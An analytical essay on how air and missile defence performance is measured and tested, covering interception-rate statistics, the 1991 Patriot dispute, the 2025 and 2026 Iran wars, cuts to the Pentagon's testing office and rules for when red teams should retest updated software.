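An attacker may get more drones through by buying jet-powered ones, even though they cost more. If a jet-powered drone costs three times as much as a propeller-driven one, an attacker can buy ten jet-powered drones for the price of 30 propeller-driven ones. On average, five of the ten get through, compared with 1.5 of the 30. The jet-powered drone remains the better purchase until it costs ten times as much. Testers should therefore report the interception rate for each type of attack, along with the number of trials, and highlight the lowest rate.

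### Failures that arrive together

Defenders often fire two interceptors at one target. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the time, and the pair stops 96 per cent of targets. The two shots may share a weakness, however, such as a radar that puts the target in the wrong place or a classifier that picks the decoy. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared weakness defeats both, the rate is

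0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864,

or 86.4 per cent. Further shots of the same kind cannot raise it above 90 per cent. A second interceptor of a different type, which does not share the weakness, would raise it to 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 94.4 per cent.

The failures then happen together, as they do when a raid consists of identical drones that all confuse the same detector. If the weakness affects one in ten missile types, and each raid consists of 20 missiles of one type, the average of 2.7 leakers per raid includes occasional raids in which all 20 get through.

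Tests can easily miss this. Even a huge test programme, with ten raids of 20 missiles each, would have a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of not including the bad type. The testers would then have 200 results with a success rate of about 96 per cent and no sign of the problem. They would learn more from testing 20 types of attack with ten missiles each.

A Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had this kind of weakness in the 1991 Gulf War. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that a software fault made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. After running continuously for more than 100 hours, the battery looked for an Iraqi missile in the wrong place and failed to intercept it. Extra interceptors would not have helped, because every shot relied on the same calculation. A short test would not have revealed the fault. Two weeks before the failure, the Army had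 received Israeli data showing some loss of accuracy.

An interception rate that counts only engaged weapons excludes any missile the battery never fired at, so it can leave out the worst failures.

### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War was the first in which a missile defence fired at real ballistic missiles, and it led to the longest public dispute about an interception rate. Iraq attacked Israel and Saudi Arabia with a longer-range version of the Soviet Scud. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists, reports that about 80 of these missiles came down in or near the two countries and that Patriot batteries engaged about 44 of them.

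During the war, President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) reports. The Army put the figure at 96 per cent in March 1991, then lowered it to 69 per cent that May and 59 per cent in April 1992.

The last figure corresponds to 26 successes in 44 engagements. The same 26 successes amount to about 33 per cent of the 80 missiles that arrived and 16 per cent of the 158 Patriots fired. Many of the 80 did not threaten a defended area, so 33 per cent is too harsh a measure of the weapon. The 16 per cent reflects a real problem, because the Scuds tended to break up in flight and the batteries often fired at the pieces. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) found that at least 45 per cent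 of the Patriots were fired at debris or false targets.

People also disagreed about what counted as a success. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), early claims counted an interception whenever a Patriot came within lethal range and its fuse went off. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still record a probable kill. The Army's later assessments counted a Scud as stopped if Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or pushed it outside the protected area. An Israeli assessment treated any explosion on the ground as a failure. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Army claimed about 35 hits on Scuds but only about two dozen destroyed warheads.

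The Army had little data to settle any of this. Its Patriot units did not routinely record engagements, apparently for fear that recorders would make the system malfunction. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO testimony to Congress, describes the two documents behind the Army's estimate of about 70 per cent. One was a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, and in several of the underlying records, operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The other was a laboratory report covering a third of the Saudi engagements. It counted a warhead as destroyed by Patriot unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units never looked. One engineer inspected the sites days or weeks later, when people had often filled in the craters.

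Counting a warhead as destroyed whenever searchers find no damage from it can inflate the interception rate. Suppose Patriot engages 40 warheads and destroys ten, and searchers find damage from only 15 of the 30 that reach the ground. The other 15 are counted as kills, so the reported rate is 25 out of 40, or 63 per cent, when the true rate is 25 per cent.

After the Army revised its study, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, in about 9 per cent of engagements. In another 16 per cent it found weaker evidence, such as radar data showing a Patriot passing close to its target. GAO concluded that the data needed to measure Patriot's performance did not exist. Patriot may or may not have destroyed the Scuds that nobody examined. Slate and others have since misreported the 9 per cent as the share of Scuds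 that Patriot destroyed.

### The argument over the videotapes

In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) and later work, the Army's strongest critics, two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used television footage to assess up to 29 of the 44 engagements. They found no destroyed warheads and at least 26 failures.

News cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud warhead at high altitude moved about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres of the warhead to destroy it, so the footage was too coarse to confirm a hit, but it could show a miss of several hundred metres. When the explosion covered the warhead, Lewis and Postol looked for a bright object emerging on the same course, or for a flash when the warhead hit the ground.

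If 26 of Patriot's 44 engagements failed, the Army's success rate of 59 per cent was impossible. Even if all the other 18 had succeeded, the rate would have been 41 per cent.

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) rejected the tapes as evidence. Experts from universities, industry and government told GAO that the frame rate was too low, that a single camera could not measure miss distance, and that broadcasters might have spliced footage of different engagements. GAO relied on these opinions and did no technical review of its own.

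The fullest reply is *Response to Science & Global Security Article “Technical Debate over Patriot Performance”* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999). Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, which made Patriot. They sorted the 29 scored engagements by the best evidence for failure in each:

- Extensive damage on the ground, in 8 engagements. Stein and colleagues accepted these as failures.
- A flash on the ground without reported heavy damage, in 12. They argued that a disabled Scud could produce a flash merely by hitting the ground, since an intact missile releases about twice as much energy on impact as the explosive in its warhead.
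- An apparent clear miss on video, in 4. For two of these, they said, searchers had recovered Scud debris that contained fragment holes or Patriot parts.
- A bright object that emerged from the explosion, in 3, and other reasons in 2.

Whether the tapes contradict the Army depends on how the flashes are interpreted. The eight agreed failures fit within the 18 that the Army conceded, but adding the 12 flashes makes 20. Sullivan and colleagues judged the flashes consistent with exploding warheads, and noted that six other flashes came with extensive damage. Stein and colleagues made the fair point that the flashes could still have had another cause, but they offered no positive evidence that most of the 12 warheads had failed to explode.

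Evidence from Israel, which searched the ground faster and more thoroughly, also counts against the Army's claims. The Army claimed success in about 40 per cent of engagements there, or roughly six Scuds. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, and General Dan Shomron, its military chief, later said that Patriot had stopped at most one Scud. Patriot's true rate over Israel was therefore probably well below the Army's estimate. Nobody can give a reliable figure for Saudi Arabia, because few people searched the ground there.

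The dispute could have ended sooner if the Pentagon had accepted the American Physical Society's 1994 offer to study the tapes together with the Army's classified data, but it replied that another review would add little. A small team of officials from the Patriot office, related Army offices and Raytheon, which the Army paid $520,000 for analysis, had made the Army's own assessment. Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer should not be the only ones to judge its performance in war. They also recommended sending technical staff with new weapons solely to collect data. Stein and colleagues, who disputed much of the review, agreed almost completely with these lessons.

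### Israel and Iran, June 2025

The 12-day war of June 2025 produced better counts but the same confusion about denominators. Most of the public analysis comes from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington group that favours close US-Israeli military ties. Its *Defending Israel Against the Iranian Missile Threat* estimates that Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. Its *Operation Rising Lion Exposes Strain on U.S.-Israel Air Defenses* counts 273 interceptions of threatening missiles and 49 hits.

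| Statement | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of launched missiles that the defence stopped | 273 / 550 | 50% |
| Share of threatening missiles that the defence stopped | 273 / (273 + 49) | 85% |
| Share of launched missiles that did not hit | (550 − 49) / 550 | 91% |

Israel's defence ministry reports an interception rate of 86 per cent. JNS's *Israeli missile defense prevented $15b in damage during Iran war* and FDD's *Israeli Assessment of Recent Conflict With Iran Reveals 86 Percent Success Rate* (2025) both present this as a share of the missiles launched. On that basis, there would have been about 470 interceptions, some 200 more than JINSA counted. The ministry's figure is much closer to JINSA's rate for threatening missiles, so it is probably a share of those missiles only. The other 228 missiles in JINSA's count presumably failed in flight or fell where they could do no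 harm.

The average also conceals a decline during the war. JINSA's *Through Trial and Error, Iran Found Gaps in Israel’s Storied Air Defenses*, an extract from a Wall Street Journal article, reports that 8 per cent of Iran's missiles got through in the first half of the war and 16 per cent in the second. The interception rate fell only from 92 to 84 per cent, but each missile became twice as likely to get through. On 22 June, two days before the war ended, ten of 27 missiles hit Israel. The Israeli military would not comment on JINSA's figures, but Newser's *Iran Got Better at Outsmarting Israel's Missile Shield* reports that the military acknowledged a fall from between 90 and 95 per cent at first to about 86 per cent overall.

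Iran had meanwhile moved from large night attacks to smaller daytime waves. It also fired from more places, varied the intervals between attacks and aimed at cities far apart. Ynet's *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war* adds that Iran began launching more advanced, longer-range missiles.

The timing is consistent with Iran having learned from its failures, but a change in the mix of missiles could produce the same figures. Suppose the defence stops 95 per cent of older missiles and 75 per cent of newer ones throughout the war. If newer missiles make up 15 per cent of launches in the first half and 55 per cent in the second, the overall rate falls from 92 to 84 per cent. Iran might have made that change because the newer missiles worked better, or because it was running out of older ones. Newser also mentions Israel's need to conserve costly interceptors, which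 could have let more missiles through without any skill on Iran's part.

The attacks of 22 June are hard to put down to luck. If each missile had an independent 16 per cent chance of getting through, the probability of ten or more hits from 27 would be less than 1 per cent. The probability of seeing such a day at least once is higher, because 22 June was Iran's best day of 12. Even so, the interception failures were more likely linked, through a tactic, a target area or a shortage that affected many missiles together, though the public figures cannot show which.

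The 85 per cent interception rate reflects more than the interceptors' performance. JINSA credits Israel's opening attack, which crippled Iran's missile stocks and production, with preventing a far worse result. Smaller raids are easier to stop. JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* also credits improvised cooperation led by the United States, and reports that Israel and the United States used up much of their interceptor stocks. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) calls Israel's missile defence impressive but strained. The same interceptors might have performed differently in a test against a full-sized Iranian attack, without Israeli aircraft over Iran.

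The ministry also claims that Israel stopped over 99 per cent of Iran's drones. This is encouraging, but the drones were slow and had to fly a long way to reach a prepared defence, so we can infer little from it about drones launched from a few kilometres away.

### The war of 2026

The figures for the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel are less complete, and many date from the fighting. JINSA found that defenders across the region intercepted 90 per cent of roughly 4,200 Iranian missiles and drones, according to Jewish Insider.

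This rate combines weapons that differ greatly in how hard they are to intercept. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,200 were drones. Defenders would have an overall rate of 90 per cent if they stopped 96 per cent of the drones and 75 per cent of the missiles, or if they stopped 87 per cent of the drones and nearly 98 per cent of the missiles. The first case would be much more dangerous for a city, because a ballistic missile usually carries a much larger warhead than a drone.

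Armstrong (2026), in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*, reports that one defender claimed to have intercepted 94 per cent of drones and 99 per cent of missiles by 10 March. Armstrong, of Brock University in Canada, also divides deaths by the number of missiles arriving, a measure that does not require judging which missiles threatened anything. In Israel, Iran's missiles had killed 20 people, or 4.1 per hundred missiles, compared with 5.1 per hundred in 2025.

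The difference is too small to show that the defence had improved. With 20 deaths in one war and 28 in the other, chance could easily explain it, especially as a single hit on a crowded building can kill many people. Deaths also depend on shelters, warnings and the size of the warhead. Armstrong says smaller warheads are probably why Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates together suffered only 0.6 deaths per hundred attacks.

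Iran also struck radars and communication links, which according to JINSA weakened American, Israeli and Gulf defences even while they were stopping nine weapons in ten. In Fox News' *More than 90% of Iranian missiles intercepted, dangerous imbalance emerging*, Ari Cicurel, who wrote the JINSA study, said that high interception rates "only tell part of the story" and that Iran had used cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, to achieve more hits. When calculating the rate, an analyst then has to decide whether one missile that releases 20 bomblets counts as one leaker or 20.

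JINSA called the war a "stockpile race", but an interception rate does not show how close a defender is to running out of interceptors. Suppose a country has 1,000 interceptors and fires two at each threatening missile. If it stops 90 per cent of the first 500 missiles, its rate is still 90 per cent when it runs out. If the enemy has another 200 missiles, all of them get through, and the rate for the whole war falls to 450 out of 700, or 64 per cent.

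JINSA's *A Dangerous Imbalance Is Emerging* attributes part of the high interception rate to forces the United States sent before the war, including THAAD and Patriot batteries, two carrier strike groups and about 200 fighter aircraft. A surprise attack would have met a weaker defence. American strikes also reduced the number of weapons the defenders faced, and the White House said that Iran's missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90 per cent.

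### What DOT&E takes from combat

In its fiscal year 2025 assessment, DOT&E treats combat as evidence but draws cautious conclusions from it. It lists sustained operations during the 12-day war among four significant new capabilities that the Missile Defense Agency tested or demonstrated that year. Aegis destroyers engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel. THAAD demonstrated capability against Iranian and Houthi missiles, and the AN/TPY-2 radars showed they could track missiles in raids. When Iran fired a salvo at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, Patriot "showed some capability in defending against a raid scenario".

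DOT&E publishes no rate for any of these, so a reader cannot tell how many missiles each system engaged or missed. Even after combat, it says THAAD still needs flight tests and simulations of more complex engagements and raids. Developers have changed THAAD's software in response to real events, and DOT&E wants operational tests of those updates too. Israel faced a similar problem in 2025, when it installed the latest version of its Arrow interceptor system only a week before the war. A combat record describes the version that fought, which developers usually then update using what they learned in the war.

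The Missile Defense Agency extensively analysed how the US network performed in real events. DOT&E calls the analysis "highly valuable" for assessing the system, improving software and tactics, and deciding what to add to the test programme. Unlike the Patriot units of 1991, the agency evidently has enough data to study. But it is also the developer, so Sullivan and colleagues' warning about developers who judge their own weapons still applies. Outsiders cannot check the analysis because it is not public.

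Patriot has fought for longer against a capable, changing enemy in Ukraine than anywhere else, but DOT&E says it lacks access to the Army data needed to assess Patriot's performance there. The agency's analysis may not fill this gap, because the Army, not the agency, manages Patriot. DOT&E, the independent tester, must therefore judge one of the main US defences without its most demanding combat record. Meanwhile, TWZ points out that repeated use in combat gives adversaries useful intelligence about Patriot's capabilities.

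Public access has also narrowed. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, reports that the Pentagon removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website and called the removal a security measure. The reports themselves were still online on 17 August.

### Whether any record isolates AI

None of these records shows how much AI contributed. The 1991 dispute concerns radar, software and interceptors that predate modern machine learning. DOT&E's 2025 assessment does not mention AI or machine learning. The published rates for 2025 and 2026 describe whole defences, including aircraft that destroyed launchers, crews who chose when to fire and sirens that sent people to shelters. A company that cites one of these rates as proof that its AI works would have to show which decisions its model made and what would have happened without the model.

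Comparing interception rates before and after an upgrade could rarely show whether the upgrade helped. Suppose a learned classifier raises the share of missiles that a defence correctly identifies from 95 to 98 per cent, and interceptors stop 90 per cent of the missiles it identifies. The interception rate rises from 85.5 to 88.2 per cent. Analysts would need about 2,450 threatening missiles with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. JINSA counted about 320 such missiles in all of June 2025.

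Comparing two classifiers on recorded attacks would require far fewer missiles than comparing their interception rates. Analysts can feed the same stored sensor data to the old classifier and the new one and count the missiles on which they disagree, if they know what each object really was. If the two disagree on 12 missiles out of 300, and the new classifier is right about 11 of them, that is good evidence that it classified those attacks better. It does not show how many more missiles the defence would have stopped, since a battery may have been out of reach or out of interceptors. A replay also cannot show what the enemy would have done differently against the new version.

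## Deciding whether to field a system on the evidence

Tests and combat records both leave gaps, so officials always have only partial evidence when they decide whether to field an air defence system. They can field it, hold it back for more testing, or send a few early copies to the units that need them most. Testers, commanders and legislators disagree about which choice is most cautious.

### The case for delay and the case for speed

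People who want independent testers to be able to delay a system worry most about false confidence. A commander who believes a new defence works may rely on it to protect a valuable site and move older defences elsewhere. If the new system has a hidden fault, the site is then less safe than before. The manufacturer and the programme office are badly placed to find the fault, because both benefit when the system passes. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* recounts that Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after failures of the Sergeant York air-defence gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle.

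The systems that DOT&E assesses presumably all have sponsors who expect them to work. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2024, DOT&E found 89 of 167 systems, or 53 per cent, operationally effective. In fiscal year 2025, it found four of 11 effective, four partly effective and three not effective. These figures cover weapons of all kinds, so they don't give a failure rate for AI-enabled defences.

Supporters of early fielding reply that people also die while a system is being tested. An interceptor that stops half the drones aimed at a city does more good than a better one still on a test range. An enemy who changes weapons every few months will be using different ones by the time a two-year test programme ends. Ukraine's trials at the front lack controls, but they test interceptors against the drones the enemy actually uses. GAO found that earlier Pentagon reforms had failed to speed up deliveries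 and left "slow, linear development approaches" in place. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the case for early fielding in November 2025, according to Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

A small calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose the existing defence of a base stops 50 of every 100 missiles. A replacement would stop 70 if it works as intended but only 30 if it has a serious fault, and the chance of such a fault is f. On average, the replacement stops

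70(1 − f) + 30f = 70 − 40f,

which is better than 50 as long as f is below 50 per cent. But an enemy who discovers the fault may be able to defeat the system completely. The average is then 70(1 − f), and f has to be below about 29 per cent. If the base has no defence, or keeps the old one running as well, the new system helps at almost any value of f, provided that it doesn't interfere with the old one. The decision therefore depends on what the new system replaces and on whether an enemy could find and exploit its faults, which a red team can help to estimate.

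Early fielding provides better evidence only if somebody attacks the system and independent testers can see the records. DOT&E still cannot see the records for Patriot in Ukraine.

### The 2026 audit of DOT&E

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, to cut its staff and drop any function that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) reports that the office went from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, although Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* notes that only 106 of the 126 had been filled. By January 2026 it had 45.

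The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The number of programmes per authorised position still rose from about 2.1 to 5.8 after the staff cut, and was about 3.8 with 45 positions. This is a rough measure of workload, because programmes differ in size and some staff are administrators.

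Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They reported a particular shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which air defences need to survive jamming. The reorganisation also eliminated the directorate that covered missile defence, space and networks, according to Military Times. Work on a support contract also stopped, disrupting DOT&E's access to test data for about two months.

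GAO also examined the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that lets the armed services build prototypes or field equipment without many of the usual steps. In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of these efforts. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. Action officers feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

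GAO's evidence for the added risk comes largely from interviews with the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts, but that is only slightly reassuring, since fewer testers will document fewer faults.

The Pentagon offered no public rebuttal in the audit, giving GAO only technical comments on a draft. In his 2025 memo, Hegseth argued that DOT&E duplicated other work and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. He also said the office slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked the loss of independent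 oversight. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. By May 2026, DOT&E had not delivered the report Congress ordered on how the reorganisation affected testing.

### The case for integrated testing

The Pentagon argues more convincingly that testing can be faster and more useful if companies, developmental testers and operational testers stop working separately. In its fiscal year 2025 report, DOT&E proposes to combine their results with data from a system's early use in the field. Operational testers would join a programme sooner, when faults are cheaper to fix, and engineers would build diagnostics into the software. For a learned component, joining early could also let testers set aside some recordings for testing before the developers train on them.

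Before the cuts, DOT&E had already planned a five-year path to integrated testing in its 2019 annual report, which USNI News' *Pentagon's Director, Operational Test & Evaluation 2019 Annual Report* (2020) reproduces. The director at the time promised that no change would affect the office's position as the only independent source of authoritative operational test findings. In December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to a letter from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the Pentagon had addressed none of them by August 2026.

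However, combining data can hide a weakness. Suppose a defence stops all 40 targets in developmental flights, where engineers choose the route, but only 14 of 20 in trials against an opponent free to act as it chooses. The combined rate is 54 out of 60, or 90 per cent, but the rate in the trials most like war is 70 per cent. Somebody independent therefore has to decide which results to combine. Integrated testing also takes more of the testers' time, because they have to follow a programme for years instead of joining at the end. DOT&E will find that hard with about a third of its former positions.

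### Two radars for Guam

The Army plans to send two specially configured prototypes of its new air-defence radar, LTAMDS, to Guam under an urgent release, which allows equipment to be issued before the normal process is complete. DOT&E expects the release in the first quarter of fiscal year 2027 (October to December 2026). DOT&E doesn't say whether any of the radar's functions use machine learning, so the case is evidence only about fielding decisions.

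The Army's planned 2026 tests of the radars leave out cyber security and attacks that combine cyber methods with electronic warfare. According to the Army's documents, the radars under test also differ from the version the factory will build first. Good results would therefore be weak evidence about the production radar, and later tests of the production radar might miss faults in the two radars on Guam.

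The Army has some evidence from its 2024 assessment of three earlier prototypes, which included both stages of cyber testing, though DOT&E does not explain publicly how those radars differ from the pair for Guam. Based on that assessment, DOT&E judged the radar unsuitable for service at that point because it was unreliable and took unacceptably long to set up and pack away. DOT&E also could not assess how well the radar works against tactical ballistic missiles, because the simulations lacked valid accreditation.

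There is still a serious argument for sending the radars. The Army has postponed its full-rate production decision by almost a year, to the end of fiscal year 2028, and Guam would otherwise have to wait for radars that can watch every direction at once. Crews on the island could also collect some of the missing data on how the parts of Guam's defence work together. But unless a war begins, nobody will fire at these radars, so early fielding will show how often they break down and how well they connect to the rest of the defence, but not how they perform in a raid.

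The release is defensible if the radars add to Guam's existing defences and the Army promptly runs a cyber assessment on the two radars it sends. An intruder who got into an untested radar could use it to send false or delayed tracks to the rest of the network. But the release would be a poor basis for a production decision. DOT&E appears to take a similar view, since it has not publicly asked the Army to cancel the release. It wants the Army to label the 2026 tests an assessment of two prototypes, then run the main operational test on production radars before deciding on full-rate production.

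DOT&E plans a classified early fielding report to inform the release. The report may lead the Army to wait, but it cannot block the release.

### The test plan that DOT&E rejected

DOT&E has more direct power over test plans. In December 2024 it rejected version 26.1 of the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan, which the agency updates twice a year, because the agency lacked the resources for future flight tests. Such rejections are rare. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E approved 28 test strategies and master plans, often with conditions, and rejected one.

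The agency then received money to replace a major ship that supports flight tests, and part of the funding for a second ship and its radar. DOT&E says this resolved one of the main reasons for the refusal, but the agency does not expect the ships to be fully operational until fiscal years 2030 and 2031. The agency also began redesigning its test programme around more frequent tests, and DOT&E planned to review the changes during fiscal year 2026.

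Testing continued, and the agency kept deploying updates to its weapons. The refusal may have helped the agency get the money, although DOT&E does not claim that it did. Nothing in the public record shows that the refusal delayed any weapon, so the case is weak evidence that independent testers hold up urgent defences. It also shows that testers who can reject a plan may still be unable to stop a system from entering service.

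The agency has unusual freedom in this respect. In 2002 the defence secretary allowed it to use its own procedures and milestones, so that it could deploy missile defences as soon as the technology permitted.

### Software that changes faster than its tests

A decision to field software soon needs revisiting, because the next version arrives quickly. The US Air Force and the Royal Canadian Air Force developed Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2) to replace the command software at their air-defence sectors. It merges data into a single air picture and offers automated decision aids. DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, which describes the programme in fiscal year 2024, does not specify whether those aids use machine learning.

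The Air Force has released a new version of CBC2 every quarter since June 2023. Its operational testers observed the first five releases, which were developmental tests. They planned their own assessment of the sixth but postponed it because the software was immature. This was reasonable, since testing unfinished software would have shown little about how the finished product would perform. But quarterly releases leave little time for a full test. DOT&E published its report on the LTAMDS prototypes four months after that assessment ended. With the same delay, the Air Force would have released another version of CBC2 before the report on the tested one came out.

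Officials had also not settled what a release must achieve. In its *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025), the DoD Office of Inspector General asked the Air Force to define standards for such releases in the wider command network that CBC2 contributes to. Without a standard, programme officials can always describe a disappointing release as a step towards the next one.

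Testers cannot safely limit a retest to the part that changed. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns that a faulty line of code or an unexpected AI decision can have effects throughout a network of linked systems. Retraining can also alter a model's answers to inputs unrelated to the intended improvement.

Deciding whether to install an update is even harder during a war. If the Missile Defense Agency waited for the operational tests that DOT&E wants for THAAD's updates, crews would have to keep operating with a fault that the agency already knows about. Suppose the fault lets through ten of every 100 missiles. An update removes it, but has a 5 per cent chance of introducing another fault that lets through 40. On average, the update cuts the number that get through from ten to two. The commander should install it and keep the old version ready, while a red team immediately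 looks for the new fault.

Tests of different versions also overlap. In March 2025, DOT&E issued a classified early fielding report on one variant of the Aegis system, while operational tests continued to reveal software stability problems in its displays and radar. The Navy was preparing test plans for two later variants.

### When to call the red team back

A full red-team round for every release would be impractical. Twenty programmes with four releases a year produce 80 releases. If each round took a team six weeks, they would need more than nine teams working all year without a break. Testers therefore need rules, agreed before the first release, on which changes require a new round:

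| Change | What the red team should repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain or replace a model | Old attacks, plus new ones prepared against the new model | Its weak points may have moved |
| Developers add a new source of training data | Poisoning attempts and checks for backdoors | An enemy may control part of the source |
| A sensor or its processing changes | Physical attacks, jamming and decoys | The model receives different inputs from those in earlier tests |
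| The system connects to another network or an ally | Cyber attacks and false or duplicate tracks | Faults can pass from one system to another |
| The model moves from advising to acting, or the display changes | Raids with planted errors and real crews | People may catch fewer mistakes |
| The enemy introduces a weapon or tactic, or the defence moves to a new site | The affected attacks, even if the software is unchanged | The earlier results apply to other conditions |
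| An enemy captures equipment or steals code | Attacks with a higher level of access | Secrecy no longer protects the model |

Other changes would need only an automatic replay of past attacks. But if each minor update has an independent 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious weakness, 12 updates have a 22 per cent chance of introducing at least one. A red team should therefore return at least once a year, even if no single change requires it.

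Independent testers should decide whether a change is minor, because a programme office with a deadline has a reason to call every change minor. They could also pick a few minor releases at random for a full round of testing. In an emergency, a commander could field a change before testing is complete, provided the remaining tests have a fixed deadline and the system returns to its previous version if nobody meets it. That rule would not suit an update that fixes a fault the enemy is already exploiting, so a senior official would need the power to extend the deadline in writing.

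### Who pays, and who sees the findings

If a programme office pays the red team from its own budget, each extra week of attack costs the programme money and may bring bad news. An independent tester should control the money instead and keep enough in reserve for an unplanned round. Some pressure would remain, because the defence secretary controls DOT&E's budget request and also wants weapons fielded quickly. Congress has tried to limit that pressure. According to the letter from Warren's office, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job.

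Independence also depends on rank and access to data. The reorganisation abolished the posts of DOT&E's senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. A lower-ranking official may find it harder to tell a general that his system has failed. The two-month disruption in access to data happened because the contractor IDA manages the Pentagon's store of test records. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store.

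Different people need different parts of a red team's findings. Developers need enough detail to reproduce and repair each weakness, but the red team should withhold some attacks for the next test. Crews need to know when the system is likely to fail and what to do then, even if they never learn how the attack works. DOT&E and the members of Congress who oversee it should be able to see everything, including failed attacks and tests the programme cancelled.

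Public access to test evidence is now in dispute. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to people with a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon argued that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

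The concern is reasonable, because one report may reveal little, but software could compare 25 of them and show which faults recur and how long they take to repair. The concern is a weaker reason to withdraw old reports, since any state that wanted them has had years to copy them, and POGO has posted them again. The restriction also appears to conflict with the law. Greg Williams, POGO's defence policy director, points to a 1983 law that calls for an unclassified annual report and a 2011 law that requires such reports to Congress to be posted online. Officials also took the reports off the website for a time after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they still gave paper copies to news organisations.

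Outsiders who check the Pentagon's claims cannot receive the classified briefings available to legislators. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which opposes the planned Golden Dome missile shield, argues in Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that Congress will also have much less information when deciding on such programmes. The Pentagon estimates the shield will cost about $175 billion, and other estimates are many times higher.

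DOT&E's account of LTAMDS shows that a useful public report need not help an attacker much. It tells readers that the radar was unreliable and that its performance against ballistic missiles was unknown, but it gives no failure rates or cyber flaws. The sentence about the missing cyber tests is harder to defend, because it could encourage an enemy to look for a way in. Yet without it, few people outside the programme would know to ask for the tests. A delay could meet both concerns if it had a firm end date:

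| Publish at once | Publish after repair or one year, whichever comes first | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whether units have the version that the red team attacked | Which kinds of attack the tests left out | How each attack works |
| Who paid the red team and who chose the attacks | Results for each broad kind of attack | The exact conditions in which the defence fails |
| The total number of attacks and how many succeeded | Whether the system entered service with known serious weaknesses | Details that would identify a vulnerable site |
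| Whether independent testers judged the tests adequate | Why officials fielded the system anyway | Intelligence about the enemy's weapons |

The one-year limit gives the programme a reason to fix weaknesses and prevents it from hiding one by leaving it unfixed. If publication would still endanger a unit in the field, DOT&E could extend the delay, but it should have to tell Congress why and set a new date.
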